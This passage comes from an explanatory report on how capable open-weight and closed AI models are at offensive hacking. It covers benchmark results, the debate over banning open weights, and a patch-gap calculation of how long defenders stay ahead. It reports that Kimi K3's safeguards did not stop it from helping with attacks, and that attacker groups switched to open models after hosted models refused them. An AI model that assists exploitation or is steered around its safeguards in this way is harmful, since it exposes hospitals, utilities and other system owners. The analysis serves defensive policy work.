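| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not given as a single figure |
| ExploitBench flaws turned into full control | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives partial credit for intermediate results such as crashing the program, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing an exploit. On the simulated network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. One success in ten shows that the attack is possible, but is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

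Kimi K3's weights therefore gave anyone with suitable hardware some ability to cross a badly run network with an attack path deliberately built into it, but little ability to break well-made software. That changed within weeks. GLM-5.3 took full control in about one in eight of Anthropic's ExploitBench attempts. Zhipu's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and says the model's cyber skill developed faster than the company expected. A developer that can make such a gain in about two months, without building a new base model, can also shorten the lag in that time.

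GLM-5.3 still looked much weaker than closed models in Irregular's tests, where it completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests. The scenarios weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is consistent with AISI's finding that open-weight models lag most on long attacks.

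### Ban them, test them or leave them alone

In July, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, more than 70 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions that is hosted on Microsoft's site. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. The list later grew to more than 200 names.

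The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that more flaws get fixed when more people look for them. They also regard a few closed models as single points of failure, which intruders can breach and which can go wrong in ways outsiders can't see. They want protections to respond to demonstrated harm. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open-weight models, later founded an alliance that calls the models "defensive assets, not liabilities".

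Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, didn't sign. In a reply three days later, he denied ever wanting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would not prevent misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, whether or not they publish the weights. Misuse is his second concern, and he thinks open-weight models may be riskier in this respect because developers can barely monitor them and can't recall them. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

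Amodei and the signatories agree about bans but disagree about what to assume without tests. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Software is different because a fix can reach millions of machines in days, although the comparison works better for organisations that take a year to install a fix.

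The signatories' argument also has a gap, because defenders can get the capable models they need through trusted access without anyone publishing weights. The advantage of open weights is that defenders can use them without asking permission. That mattered a lot when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face, and it would matter to a small firm with no time to apply for trusted access. Zhipu makes a similar argument when it objects to closed developers deciding who may use advanced defensive tools.

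Open-weight models seem to be closest to the frontier in the skills that defenders use most. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in two outside tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at about half the running cost. By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Zhipu has also listed 2,436 flaws that its models found in 269 open-source projects.

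The figures for finding flaws may overstate the ability of all these models. When Irregular reviewed successful GLM-5.3 runs on flaws planted in open-source code, it found that the model's memory of that code from training had helped in about 80% of those runs. A model that remembers the original can spot what the testers changed. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, but neither kind of model would have that advantage with a company's private code.

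The pre-release testing that Amodei proposes would settle some of this, but testing alone doesn't prevent a release. AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that Kimi K3 could cross a simulated network and that its safeguards hadn't kept it from attacking. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights four days later. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global, which means China's government would have to take part.

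### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects is among the letter's signatories, went further in early autumn. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. There would have been more incidents, he thought, but the change would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same capability and had been public for over a month without much visible effect. He thought events were disproving the predictions of disaster.

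PHP2Shell, the GitLab flaw and a run of other serious disclosures, which some people called "Black October", followed weeks later. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it and isn't a security expert. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gives more credit to people who had forecast a period of instability without calling it a disaster. He still thinks some warnings were exaggerated, and notes that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 also needed a victim to visit the attacker's website.

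The October events are weaker evidence against Lambert's argument than they look. Calif found its PHP flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and in Hacktron's small test the open-weight models couldn't adapt the exploit to a new server. Nobody has shown that an open-weight model caused any of the confirmed PHP2Shell break-ins.

His original evidence has a different problem, which is that GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had had almost five months with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave defenders access, with finding more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Firefox alone received hundreds of fixes. If the weights had been public in April, attackers could have searched the same software before any of those fixes existed. A quiet September after that head start doesn't show what would have happened without it, and is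 at least as consistent with the head start having worked.

Amodei's company has an obvious interest in that second reading, and finding 10,000 flaws doesn't mean they were fixed. A month was also too short to judge by, because intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of two weeks, and victims often take longer to disclose a break-in publicly.

### What a few months are worth

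The head start is the main thing that refusals and hosted safeguards on closed models can still buy. Suppose that a new closed model can find and exploit a certain weakness, that its safeguards keep attackers from using it, and that an equally capable open-weight model appears L months later. If the owner takes P months to fix the weakness, counting from the closed model's arrival, then, by the patch-gap formula, attackers can use it for

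max(0, P − L)

months. Without any safeguards, they could use it for all P months. With AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, the exposure is as follows.

| Owner fixes the weakness after | No safeguards on the closed model | Open-weight model 7 months behind | Open-weight model 4 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 0 | 2 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 5 months | 8 months |

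An owner who fixes the weakness within four months is never exposed, while one who takes a year is exposed for five to eight months. The safeguards therefore shorten the slower owner's exposure by a third to three-fifths. With the 2025 lag of six to ten months, that owner would have been exposed for only two to six months.

Owners vary in how long they take to fix a fault. In Verizon's figures, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions disappeared in almost eight months, and half of the cases of missing multi-factor authentication in about a month. If each kind of fault keeps disappearing at a steady rate, the share that remains after L months is 2^(−L/h), where h is the time it takes for half to go. About 71% of the password and permission faults would remain after four months and 55% after seven, compared with about 6% and under 1% for missing multi-factor authentication. A head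 start of four to seven months would therefore protect nearly everyone who lacks multi-factor authentication, but leave more than half of those with password or permission faults exposed.

The steady rate is too favorable to owners, because some never fix a fault. The calculation also assumes that owners know about the fault. A closed model helps them during the window only if someone uses it to search their systems or the software they run. A firm that uses Firefox benefited from Mozilla's searching just by installing updates, but nobody was checking the firm's file permissions.

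It also assumes that the safeguards work, and attackers have often bypassed the safeguards on hosted models. If the safeguards kept out only half the attackers, the owner would get half the benefit during those months. Stolen accounts reduce the benefit further, although the most restricted models seem to have held up better than the public ones.

However, each new closed model gives defenders another few months' head start with a better tool, and developers can use it to check new code before releasing it. As long as open-weight models lag behind, careful owners can stay ahead of attackers who rely on them. If the lag shrank to two months, an owner who needs four months to respond would be exposed for two months every time a model made a new kind of flaw easy to find.

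### Why attackers still use hosted models

An attacker who has downloaded the weights still needs the hardware to run them. Callahan reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips including Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. Holding Kimi K3 in memory would take at least 12 H200s, far more than an ordinary criminal has at home.

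But attackers can rent access to a model. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For illustration, if an attempt costs $50 and one in ten succeeds, each successful attack costs $500 in model fees, about 1% of the roughly $43,000 that the earlier example gave as the average return on a ransomware attack.

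Renting a hosted model restores some of the control that open weights remove. A company that runs GLM-5.2 for customers can keep logs, close accounts and respond to police requests, though it may choose not to. An attacker who instead rents bare machines and installs an altered model avoids most of these controls and leaves little more than a payment record, which may trace back to a stolen card.

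Cost is therefore a weak explanation for why the attackers in the logs that Cisco Talos studied mostly used closed models, and the models' greater hacking ability is a better one. On a CAISI set of difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and GPT-5.5, with its hosted safeguards off, solved 70.5%. By the rule from the second section, an attacker does better with GLM-5.2 only if GPT-5.5 would help with fewer than 56% of such requests. OpenAI's published version of GPT-5.6 Sol completes only 1.5% of requests for advanced attack work, which would make the open-weight model the clear choice for that work. Hosted models have refused requests that pass as routine testing so rarely that the more capable closed model is the better choice for those.

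That fits the CyberCartel group's practice of switching to Kimi after a refusal. Each refusal hindered the group only to the extent that Kimi was worse at the refused task. That gap may be large for a long attack and almost nothing for writing a script.

The logs probably overrepresent attackers who prefer hosted models, though. Talos found them on machines running popular coding tools, most of which use closed models by default, and nobody has comparable data on people who run models themselves. Axios reports that the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August, and there may be many more cases like it.

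### The "Defender's Window"

OpenAI's public message centers on giving defenders a head start. In *The Defender's Window*, co-founder Greg Brockman explains that this is why the company began giving its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders earlier in 2026. He writes that open-weight models were only a few months behind and that one due at the end of August was likely to speed up attacks significantly. He didn't name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* (2026) reports that his post links to GLM-5.3.

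Brockman's advice amounts to making P smaller than L. He wants organisations to give their security staff an AI agent now, starting with services exposed to the internet, and have it sort through known but unfixed flaws. He also wants agents to check new code before it is deployed and draft the repairs, with people reviewing the important ones. He recommends arranging access to a less restricted model before an incident, which would have prevented Hugging Face's trouble with refusals.

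For example, he asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check his own website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. He was the site's only owner, nobody's job depended on it, and he could approve every change himself. A hospital that finds 13 problems may have to schedule downtime, ask a supplier and test each repair. AI shortens the search much more than those steps, and the calculation above uses the whole of P, including those steps.

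Brockman sells the kind of tool he recommends, though he mentions that OpenAI has plenty of competitors. OpenAI's position on open weights is also more complicated than the essay suggests, because it signed the July letter and so opposes restrictions on the models it expects to close the window. The two views are compatible if the window will close whatever governments do, or if defenders will eventually have the advantage. Brockman seems to believe the latter. He expects models to write very secure code and to prove mathematically that software is free of certain kinds of flaws. If he is right, attackers' access to strong models is a temporary danger and a few months' delay could help a great deal, but the delay only postpones the attacks if much of the world's software never gets replaced.

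The organisations with the most to lose may benefit least from the delay. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. When OpenAI announced help for such defenders, it described the window as narrowing and noted that many of them have small staffs and budgets and maintain old, complicated systems. These owners are the most likely to take twelve months to make a repair, which at the current lag would leave them exposed for five to eight of those months.
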